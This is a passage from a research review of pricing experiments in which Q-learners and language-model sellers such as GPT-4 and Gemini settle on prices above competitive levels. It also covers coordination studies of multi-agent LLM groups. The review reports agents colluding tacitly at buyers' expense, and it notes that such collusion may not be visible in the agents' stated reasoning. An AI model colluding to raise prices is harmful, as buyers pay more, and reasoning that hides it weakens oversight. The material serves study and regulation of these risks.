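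In the only equilibrium, both firms chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of about 28% and a discount factor of 0.22. Their prices were erratic but on average only slightly above the competitive level. In the pairs of settings that were best for the firms jointly, the two firms' settings differed and at least one program explored heavily. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to choose their settings together, which they regard as explicit collusion.

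The models differ in several ways, including the type of goods and the programs' memory, but the crucial assumption is whether losses during learning reduce a firm's payoff. In Conjeaud's model, losses during any finite learning period disappear from the long-run average, and the random starting estimates stand for an earlier exploration phase that costs the firms nothing. In the other model, every bad price a program tries lowers its firm's payoff. When Carissimo and colleagues instead scored their programs on the pricing rules learned by the end, the equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99 and the exploration rate from 28% to 44%.

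The two results are compatible because Conjeaud counts any payoff above the competitive level as collusive, which includes the slightly raised profits in the equilibrium that Carissimo and colleagues found. Conjeaud proves that firms free to choose their exploration rates still earn more than competitive profits in the long run, but not that buyers would pay much more. Carissimo and colleagues show that, in one small market, firms that pay for learning would not choose settings that lead to very high prices.

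Its legal conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. Two firms could adopt the same default settings from a software package without any agreement, and without checking whether other settings would earn more. Carissimo and colleagues also argue that no firm acting alone would choose a fading exploration schedule like the one in the 2020 pricing simulations, but they simulated only constant rates. A firm could find its best settings this way only if it knew what its rival might be running, and the search took a week of massively parallel computing even for seven prices.

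### Trained agents that meet unfamiliar opponents

A firm could train its pricing program in a simulation, where mistakes lose no money, and then release it into a real market. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied this case in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the standard differentiated market and sorted the resulting pricing policies by two measures: how much a policy earned with its training partner, and how well it did against an opponent that exploited it as fully as possible. Each firm then chose one of ten combinations of policy type and learning rate. Its program played 10,000 rounds against an opponent it had not trained with, and kept learning as it played. If prices change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months.

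When both firms had a unit cost of 1, there was one equilibrium in which both chose a high learning rate of 0.5 and policies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit. The profit gain was about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the firms randomised between such policies and ones that were harder to exploit, and the profit gain was about 0.50. Pairs that had trained together had profit gains above 0.80.

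Unlike the frozen Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired with unfamiliar partners, these agents could adapt, and the firms could choose which kind of policy to release. High prices can therefore persist after a change of partner, even when firms count profits from the first round after release.

This result depends on the market and on the agents' starting estimates. When both firms' costs were 0.8 instead of 1, in the only equilibrium without randomising, both chose a very low learning rate and policies that had colluded little in training. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, the lower-cost firm chose such policies and collusion did not last. In the 2020 simulations, by contrast, Q-learners with identical settings colluded despite unequal costs. Profit gains were also lower when the firms could choose agents with more pessimistic starting estimates.

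Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with UCB. UCB policies colluded with their training partners, but opponents designed to exploit them often succeeded. UCB agents colluded more than Q-learners overall, yet a Q-learner with random starting estimates was a best reply to most UCB agents. A firm that expects its rival to use UCB may therefore prefer another algorithm, so the high prices that result when both firms use UCB may never arise.

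An agent's configuration file describes how it will respond to a rival, but the price also depends on which rival it meets. In the first experiment, PPO with the same configuration priced competitively against five of the seven learners and well above the competitive level against the other two. To forecast a price, an outsider needs the files of all the sellers, or at least a list of likely rivals to test against. The number of pairings to test grows quickly, from 28 for seven learners to 5,050 for a hundred, even with only one configuration per learner.

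## Experiments with language-model pricing agents

A language model can set prices without first training in the market because it has already learned from large amounts of text and the firm states its goal in ordinary language. The objection that agents learn too slowly is therefore weaker for these experiments than for those with Q-learners. Pairs of language models have settled on high prices in about 200 periods (eight days if prices change hourly), while Q-learners needed 850,000 periods. But a language-model agent's code contains few of the settings that govern a Q-learner, so it provides less information for predicting prices.

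### How a language model sets a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built the design that most later experiments follow. In each period, a program sends each seller's model a prompt with the seller's goal, its unit cost, a rough price ceiling, the last 100 periods of prices, sales and profits, the model's notes from the previous period, and instructions on how to reply. The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. The program then calculates sales from a demand formula that the prompts don't include. A model keeps nothing between calls, so it can carry a plan forward only through its notes.

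This loop has no equivalent of a learning rate set in code. The model's weights stay fixed and only the text in the prompt changes, so how far one bad result moves the next price depends on how the model responds to that text.

Language-model agents also have no exploration schedule. The closest setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words but does not determine how widely the agent tests prices. In several experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents at a temperature of 0.7 repeated the same price in each of their last 50 decisions. In a run from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), one agent opened at 5.00 and then moved between 2.50 and 2.00, while its identically configured rival opened at 1.80 and stayed between 1.80 and 2.00.

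Researchers can estimate an agent's updating rule after the agent has run. Bichler and colleagues did this for a language model that gave a probability for each of 21 prices. The fitted rule puts 55 to 60% of the weight on the agent's own recent prices. The rest goes to a search that favours recently profitable prices and penalises prices above the one the agent has been using most. When this rule replaced the language model in the same markets, its final prices differed from the model's by 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0.10 to 0.36. But the estimates apply to one model used in one way, and the researchers needed records of its behaviour to make them.

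### Prompt wording as a cause

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in the standard market with differentiated products for 300 periods. They compared two prompts, both with instructions to maximise long-run profit and explore many strategies. The profitability prompt also included an instruction not to take actions "which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive tests and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

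Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices over the last 50 periods, with 21 runs per prompt. Prices were much higher under the profitability prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. The rest of the design was the same, so the wording caused the difference. Extra information in one prompt probably doesn't explain the effect, because agents with the profitability prompt answered correctly when asked whether a lower price usually sells more. However, the prompts differ in several phrases, and the comparison doesn't show which of them matters.

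The agents' notes offer some evidence about why prices were high. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Inserting text in favour of undercutting had the opposite effect, so deleting the old notes cannot explain both results. Still, fewer than 3 in 1,000 sentences mentioned price wars, which suggests that concern about them explains only part of the high prices.

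*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices under the profitability prompt, though price levels were lower than in the earlier experiment. Under that prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The ranking of the two prompts therefore held for a second model, but the finding that both lead to prices above the competitive level did not.

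The evidence for punishment held up less well in Garra's runs. Fish and colleagues estimated that for each unit increase in a rival's price, a seller's price in the next period was 0.10 higher under the profitability prompt and 0.02 higher under the undercutting prompt. This fits the idea that stronger rewards and punishments sustain higher prices. Garra's estimates were 0.08 and 0.17, so the prompt with the higher prices produced the weaker response. Garra notes that prices in these runs may have settled too early for the estimates to be informative.

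Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a much smaller test of prompt wording in a market where firms choose quantities. They report that when the prompt stressed efficiency, two agents built on Google's Gemini split two products between them after two rounds. When the prompt was about dominating the competition, the agents reached only a partial split, after five rounds. Each version ran for just ten rounds, and nearly every line of the prompt differed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of any particular word.

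### Patience, data and the type of rival

Keppo and colleagues kept the wording of the prompt constant and varied other features. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and competed in the standard differentiated market, where the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive one. The prompt stated each agent's discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each row of the table averages ten runs.

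| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Periods until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| Patient agent and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
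| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

Before running the experiments, Keppo and colleagues derived two predictions from a model in which sellers use grim trigger. One is that both sellers must be patient enough, so replacing one with a myopic seller should weaken collusion. The other concerns data access. Let ρ be the probability that a seller's rival detects an undercut. With C, D and N again standing for the profits from joint high pricing, undercutting and competition, undercutting does not pay if

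δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ × (C − N)]

In the example prisoner's dilemma, this threshold is 1/(1 + 2ρ). It is one third if the rival always detects an undercut, two thirds if it does so a quarter of the time, and 1 if it never does. Worse data should therefore make collusion harder.

Prices moved in the predicted direction in both cases, but the theory doesn't explain their levels. A seller with a discount factor of 0 always undercuts when doing so is profitable, so the patient and myopic pair should have priced at the competitive level, not 10% above it. With a discount factor of 0.95, a detection probability of about 3% would be enough to sustain the high price in the example game. A seller that cannot see its rival's price can still notice a drop in its own sales, so the theory alone does not imply that unequal data would lower prices much.

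The demand formula suggests a simpler explanation that involves no punishment. If a rival charges 1.65, a seller earns the most in that period by charging about 1.55, well above the competitive 1.47. So when one seller keeps its price high, the other has a reason to raise its own. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. In the corresponding run with unequal data, the agent without its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the better-informed one charged 1.55, close to its best reply of 1.53.

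Keppo and colleagues attribute the lower price in the data experiment to the inequality between the sellers. They did not test a pair in which neither seller saw the other's prices, so the cause could also be the missing information. Bichler and colleagues tested such pairs with another model and found that prices fell there too, although the runs varied widely.

The theory made no prediction about Q-learners. Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion failed because a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation, and they suggest that regulators encourage firms to use diverse algorithms. But the Q-learners had trained with other Q-learners, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw a similar price collapse when they paired frozen Q-learners with unfamiliar ones. The change of partner may therefore matter more than the language model. Because those runs never converged,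 the 2% and 8% figures use the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last period, which understates the average price.

Other experiments show that prices can stay high when the rival is a different type of agent. How the rival sets its prices seems to matter more than whether it is a different type. Bichler and colleagues ran a language model against several learning algorithms in the same differentiated market. On the price index from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), the language model's price was 0.36 against Exp3, about 0.2 against UCB and PPO, and 0.04 against a learner that used its rival's price to evaluate every option. But it was 1.04 against a fixed rule that always priced one step below the language model's last price. Fish and colleagues also report that high prices survive when firms use different pricing agents.

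The theory also did not predict the result for models of unequal size. In one run, the larger model's notes mentioned avoiding a price war 97 times in the first 344 rounds, and the smaller model gradually moved to prices near the larger one's. Keppo and colleagues interpret this as the smaller model following the larger one's lead, which would explain why the difference in size did not lower prices here. Their interpretation is based on a single run and the agents' own explanations. According to Bichler and colleagues, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that collusive outcomes need not be visible in such explanations.

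### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues found prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. This decline fits the usual theory that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, but the rise in prices from two sellers to three does not.

These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. Under the same demand formula, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. The table shows the results recalculated with the benchmarks for each number of sellers.

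| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above own competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Measured against the right benchmarks, the three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. The five sellers did not price competitively either, since even their lowest price, 1.51, was above the competitive level. The study concludes that collusion did not emerge among the five because their prices never stayed within 5% of each other for long enough. But that criterion measures only how similar the prices are, and sellers can charge different prices that are all too high.

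Single runs by Bichler and colleagues point to a different pattern. In a market with identical goods, three language-model sellers repeatedly undercut each other and then restored a high price, and the market price averaged 0.26 over the final 100 periods. Four such sellers stayed at the ceiling of 0.36. These runs show that a prediction based only on the number of sellers can't assume prices fall with each one added. Nobody has repeated the runs, so they don't establish that four sellers collude more easily than three.

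### What the model sees and how it answers

Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of deploying Gemini 3 Flash in the market they had used for their seven learning algorithms. The single-price deployment follows the design by Fish and colleagues. Every period, the model receives a list of past periods, including the rival's prices, and outputs one price. In the distribution deployment, the model receives a table of how well each price has performed for it, without the rival's prices. It then assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and a program uses these probabilities to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 periods.

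With two single-price sellers, the market price averaged 85% of the way from cost to the ceiling. With two distribution sellers it averaged 5%, which is within the competitive range. Both pairs used the same model, so knowing the model would not have been enough to forecast either result. Knowing the prompt would not have been enough either. The 50-period version used the profitability wording under which GPT-4 earned close to monopoly profits, but its prices were as low as those of the 25-period version, which had a neutral prompt.

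The comparison does not show which component was responsible. The two deployments differ in the form of the answer, the form of the history, access to the rival's prices and the time between decisions. In the 25-period version, they also differ in the wording of the goal. Bichler and colleagues therefore changed the components separately and in combination in the differentiated market, with five runs of each version.

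| Change to the single-price deployment | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Model picks from 21 listed prices | 1.09 |
| Model gives probabilities for the listed prices | 1.07 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| Summarised history | 0.53 |
| Summarised history, rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| Summarised history, rival's price hidden, probabilities | 0.24 |
| The same, with a decision every 50 periods | 0.14 |

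Summarising the history lowered prices, but changing the form of the answer alone did not. The summary was the only single change for which all five runs fell below the range of the unchanged deployment. Hiding the rival's price had a similar average effect, but individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. The amount of history did not explain the summary's effect, since the index was 1.13 when the model saw only the last five periods in the original list form and picked from the listed prices.

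The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When agents saw the full list of past periods and the rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, for instance how it might react or whether a price war was likely. When they saw a summary without the rival's prices, at most 6% did, and the notes dealt mainly with which of the agent's own prices had worked. An agent that sees a sequence of moves may be more likely to treat pricing as an interaction with a rival, but the notes can't prove that this reasoning caused the prices.

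These tests are stronger evidence for the effect of the summarised history than the original comparison. However, they cover only one model and one market, and even the version with every change set prices about a seventh of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

### Markets with mixed deployments

Hiding a price can have other effects when sellers have different deployments. Bichler and colleagues paired a single-price seller with one that gave probabilities each period from a summarised history. When both saw each other's prices, the single-price seller charged the ceiling of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. The other seller matched it in two thirds of those periods. In the rest, it priced one step lower and took the whole market, which gave it 66% of the profit overall. The market price averaged 0.356.

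In a second run, the seller with the summarised history did not see its rival's price. It could infer from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it raised its price as the single-price seller did, usually staying below it. The single-price seller occasionally cut its price to win customers back, then returned to a high level. The market price averaged 0.26, lower than in the first run but more than twice the highest competitive price. The less informed seller earned 71% of the profit.

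Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest" because one seller holds or restores a high price and another profits by pricing below it. The study did not calculate how each agent would respond to every possible deviation, so it is unknown whether the pattern is collusion.

With three sellers, mixing the deployments led to competitive prices. In three runs that combined single-price and distribution sellers, the market price ended between 0.112 and 0.118. Each combination was run only once, so these results are not enough to estimate how often mixing leads to competitive prices.

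Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover what the agent observes, how the history is presented, what the agent remembers, how often it decides and which rivals it is likely to meet, as well as the prompt and the underlying model. Their results support this for Gemini 3 Flash, whose prices ranged from near the ceiling to near cost depending on how it was deployed.

### Instructions, penalties and a new seller

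Prompt wording can also lower prices. Keppo and colleagues told agents built on GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, to avoid collusion, without saying how. The average price of two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price and barely above the unit cost of 1. At that price each seller earns about 0.02 per period, compared with 0.22 under competition. Even a seller that ignored its rival's future reactions would have charged more, so the agents did more than stop colluding. Few firms would keep an instruction that costs them nine tenths of their competitive profit, and Keppo and colleagues add that a regulator could hardly check whether firms were using it.

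Garra tested a milder warning that the market was monitored, along with two measures that did not rely on the prompt. In one, a program estimated the probability that a regulator would detect overpricing and deducted the expected damages from each seller's profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the formula. The other added a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. The table shows the price index in seven runs per cell. For the last row, Garra recalculated the benchmarks to include the new seller.

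| Measure | Profitability prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning reduced prices under the profitability prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive level. Expected damages brought the average price close to that level. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' notes that they had recognised the penalty, so high prices may have just looked less profitable to them. An effect that works through profits is easier to predict than one that works through wording, because it doesn't depend on how a particular model interprets a warning.

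Garra also reports that the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant with either the warning or the damages. This is weak evidence that the wording stopped mattering, because each condition had only seven runs and the gap in the index was still 0.29 with the warning and 0.17 with the damages.

Adding a third seller lowered prices here but raised them in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. This may be because Garra's newcomer ignored the others' prices and kept its own near the old competitive level, while the third seller in the other study was another patient language model that could join in at a higher price.

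### What held across models and prompts

The most robust finding is that two agents tend to charge more than the competitive price when they aim for long-run profit and see a full list of past prices. Fish and colleagues found this with GPT-4 and later with GPT-5.2, and Bichler and colleagues found it with Gemini 3 Flash. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports tacit collusion with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that has only 7 billion parameters. Those agents colluded even though the prices in their initial history were within 0.05 of the competitive level. The clearest exception is DeepSeek-V3.1 with the undercutting prompt. However, all these experiments use much the same loop, so researchers have tested the finding across models far more than across deployments.

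In both models that Keppo and colleagues tested, agents told to be patient set higher prices than agents told to be myopic, but price levels differed greatly between the models. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents priced 57% above the competitive level, and two myopic ones priced 29% below it. The myopic agents had been told to maximise immediate profit, but their price of 1.05 clearly failed to do so. The patience value in the prompt changed the agents' behaviour, but it did not work like the discount factor in the theory.

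Differences between the sellers also lowered the price with GPT-5-mini, from 57% above the competitive level with two patient agents to 36% when one agent was myopic and 42% when one lacked its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues take this as confirmation that such differences weaken collusion, but the unequal pairs' profits seem to have been much closer to the monopoly level. If both sellers charge the reported average price, the profit gain is about 0.14 for the two patient agents, 0.96 for the patient and myopic pair and 0.83 for the pair with unequal data. The two patient agents gain least because their price is far above the monopoly price, so buyers purchase much less.

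The reasoning setting can change how sellers split the profit without changing the price much. Bichler and colleagues paired two single-price sellers built on GPT-5.6 Terra, one with a full history and one with a summary. Without extended reasoning, both stayed at the ceiling and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the market price was still about 90% of the way from cost to the ceiling, but the seller with the full history took 96% of the profit. These were again single runs. They also show that the summarised history, which lowered prices when both Gemini sellers had it, does not guarantee low prices when only one seller has it.

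## Coordination experiments outside pricing

When sellers coordinate, they gain at their customers' expense. In many other tasks, coordination is the purpose of the system or harms nobody, as when robots share a corridor or a group of agents settles on a name for something. If the lessons from pricing also hold in these tasks, they probably apply to learning agents in general and not just to markets.

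Studies outside pricing are hard to compare because they use the word "coordination" for different things. They measure how often every agent reaches a goal, how often two agents give the same answer, how much the agents' guesses jointly predict, or which of two words a group adopts. A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, ten agents that always make the same guess agree perfectly, but in one of the games below this can prevent them from ever winning.

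### Q-learners on a shared grid

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep Q-learners to walk to a single goal on a square grid. The grids had 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells per side, and the number of agents ranged from about 3% to 50% of the cell count. Each agent received a reward of −0.005 per step and 1 for reaching the goal. Yamaguchi ran 19 combinations of size and density with 50 seeds each, keeping the learning rate and exploration schedule fixed.

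The study uses two measures. One is the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The other is stability, which is high when the agents' learning errors vary little. A learning error is the gap between a Q-learner's old estimate and the new evidence. These errors vary more when other agents keep changing their behaviour. Together, the measures suggest three regimes:

- On small, sparse grids, success and stability were both high. For example, 16 agents on the 16-cell grid soon learned to arrive together and continued to do so.
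- In a fragile region, coordination kept forming and collapsing, as it did with 18 agents on the 24-cell grid.
- On larger or more crowded grids, success was close to zero. With 144 agents on the 24-cell grid, the group stayed jammed.

The boundaries of the fragile region are imprecise. Yamaguchi defines the region by its distance from the 60th percentile of each measure across the 19 combinations, so adding combinations would move the boundaries. On the 24-cell grid, the boundary is at a density of about 3% in one analysis and 6 to 8% in another. Yamaguchi also drew the boundaries after seeing the results, whereas the predictions in a study of learning predators were recorded in advance.

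Part of the collapse may come from the scoring. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of arriving, all of them would arrive 90% of the time in a group of 2, 40% in a group of 18 and less than 0.1% in a group of 144. Episodes also end once total reward reaches 0.8 per agent, which can happen in a large group before the last members arrive.

The agents share one neural network and one store of past experience, although Yamaguchi calls them fully independent. The network can treat them differently only because an identity number is attached to each agent's observations. When Yamaguchi removed these numbers on the two smaller grids, success no longer varied with density and all three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause both the coordination and its breakdown, and proposes that identical agents no longer disturb one another's learning. This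 proposed mechanism is less certain, because the shared network still changes during training and so do the actions of all the agents that use it.

In pricing, removing differences can have the opposite effect, as with the identical UCB sellers that always learn to price high.

### Focal points from common training

Suppose two agents that cannot communicate each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Every matching pair is an equilibrium, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another. People still often choose 1, 50 or 100. Options like these, which stand out to everyone, are called focal points.

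Common training could supply a focal point because two copies of a language model have learned the same associations from the same text. Suppose a model picks option A of five with probability 80% and each other option with probability 5%. Two copies agree 65% of the time, even if neither predicts the other's choice. If one copy is replaced by a model that picks option B with probability 80% and each other option with probability 5%, the two models agree only about 9% of the time.

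*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question has five options: Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players just pick an option in one version, and in another they earn points only if they match a partner. The score is the chance that two random players agree, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, it is about 1 if choices are evenly spread and 5 if everyone chooses the same one.

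| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The instruction to match raised people's scores by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by only 7 to 13%. Most of the models' agreement therefore existed before they had any reason to coordinate. That agreement also depended on the models' common origins. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of seven models from three families, people in Nottingham were clearly better at matching than the models.

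Models fail to coordinate when different things stand out to them. One question offers the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not reliably help. When told to answer as someone from Nottingham, one model with a high reasoning setting often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league. But across all the Nottingham questions, the same kind of prompt raised the matching scores of the Llama models to 2.66 and the Qwen models to 2.31.

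### Tasks in which agents must differ

The same similarity is a handicap when agents need to make different choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairing different models or raising the temperature reduced agreement in both cases. The choices changed little when the prompt described the other player as another person rather than an identical copy.

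Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar pattern in single-round games. They told each of 13 models that it was facing copies of itself, and scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. Several open-weight models scored above 0 in games that reward players for choosing the same action, but below −0.5 in games that reward choosing different actions. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in both, so sharing a model does not prevent players from coordinating on different actions. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict performance.

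In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so they cooperated part of the time even though the game had no later rounds in which to punish defection. Two sellers using the same model might likewise start with high prices before either has seen the other's behaviour. The experiment had no comparison group that wasn't told about facing copies, so it cannot show whether that information mattered. The results from Ballestero and colleagues suggest that it may not have.

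In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that gradient-based learning keeps agents with the same parameters symmetric, which often leads them to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. More capable agents don't necessarily avoid such problems. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that language models competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines.

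### A group guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a task that requires agents to share a goal but act differently. Each of ten agents guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guessed. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

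Suppose the target is 95 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, 6 and 9. The guesses of 9 total 90, which is too low, so they all guess 10, which totals 100 and is too high. No whole number is left between 9 and 10, so the group can win only if the agents guess different numbers, for example if five guess 9 and five guess 10.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt contained only the rules and advice to search by halving. The persona condition added a name, occupation and personality for each agent. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

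Riedl examined the groups' internal structure by measuring synergy, the information that agents carry only together. Suppose two agents both guess high in the next round only if exactly one of them has just guessed high. If each agent is equally likely to have guessed high or low, neither agent's last guess alone helps predict the next round. The two guesses together predict it perfectly, so all the information is synergy. If the agents instead always made the same guess, either guess would be enough, and the information would be redundant. Riedl calculated synergy for every pair in a group and compared it with the value in shuffled data to rule out patterns due to chance.

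All three conditions showed signs of synergy, but synergy did not guarantee useful cooperation. By one test, 37% of plain groups had significant synergy, compared with 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups with the extra instruction. Under a stricter version of the test, the evidence was strongest for the instructed groups. These were also the only groups in which the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error. Personas gave the agents more stable differences, such as a tendency to guess high, and the instruction strengthened these differences.

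Despite these changes, the success rate of the GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, though groups with more of both did better. The results for four other models, with about 100 groups per condition, were more favourable to personas:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
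| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Someone reading the prompts could probably have predicted that the instruction would make agents act in more complementary ways, since it directly told them to. Predicting whether the group would win was much harder. The content of the personas would not have helped, because Riedl found no effect of any particular persona or of how diverse a group's personas were.

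In a preliminary experiment with 7,150 groups, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased those odds by about 50%. Randomness can help here because it stops identical agents from making the same guesses.

### Group size and the choice of a word

Larger groups can also make an outcome more certain. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. They tested 11 word pairs with four models, and all agents in a group used the same model.

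A model's first choice was often a poor guide to the word its group adopted. Groups sometimes amplified their agents' initial preference, sometimes developed a preference when the agents had none, and sometimes reversed it. For example, Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial tendencies for "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents came to favour "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents came to favour "his".

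Agents that start out neutral can develop a bias as a group because they respond unevenly to experience. Suppose a model with no memories chooses A and B equally often, but leans slightly towards A after a failed match. In a group of 4, there is a 31% chance that at least three of the first choices are B, and this early lead can make the group settle on B. In a group of 100, the chance that at least three quarters of the first choices are B is less than one in a million, so luck matters less and the lean towards A decides the result.

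GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" fit this pattern. They had no initial preference, but 60% of 3-agent groups settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of 10, 98% of groups of 100 and 100% of groups of 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

The outcome can still be predictable from a single agent, provided the tester measures more than its first choice. An agent in this game can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues measured the model's choice probabilities for each one and used them to simulate groups, with results close to those of groups that queried the model directly. For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation:

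speed of a memory's share = chance that a random encounter leaves an agent with that memory − current share

The equation usually has two fixed points, one where all agents use the first word and one where all use the second. If only one is stable, a large group ends up at that one. If both are stable, where the group ends up depends on where it starts. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", neither is stable, and large groups never agree.

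This method requires identical agents with short memories and few options. Mixed groups are harder to forecast. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that groups of different models adopt the stronger model's word, but does not establish whether a test outside the group could identify that model in advance.

### Seeing what others did

In pricing experiments, hiding the rival's price from language-model sellers tended to lower prices. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied what agents could observe in six other games. Ten copies of a small Qwen model played 20 rounds, and each saw a summary of the group's last result. They also let some agents see the past actions of particular others, varying the number of these links from 0 to the maximum of 90.

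Letting agents observe more of the others helped, or made no difference, in three games where the group benefits if agents copy the majority. It reduced the group's total payoff in three games with free-riding or crowding. In a public-goods game, where everyone benefits from contributions but each agent would rather not contribute, groups did best when agents could not observe each other. Agents tended to copy those they observed, so free-riding spread.

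The two kinds of game separated completely, but with only three games of each kind, the p-value of 0.05 is the lowest the test could have produced. The experiment also used only one model.

Sellers face the same type of dilemma when setting prices, yet observation tends to help them. The number of agents may explain the difference. When one of two sellers undercuts, the other can respond with a price cut that hurts only the two of them. In a group of ten, an agent that stops contributing in response to one free-rider also harms the eight others.

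### Which predictors carry over

| Feature | In pricing | In other tasks |
|---|---|---|
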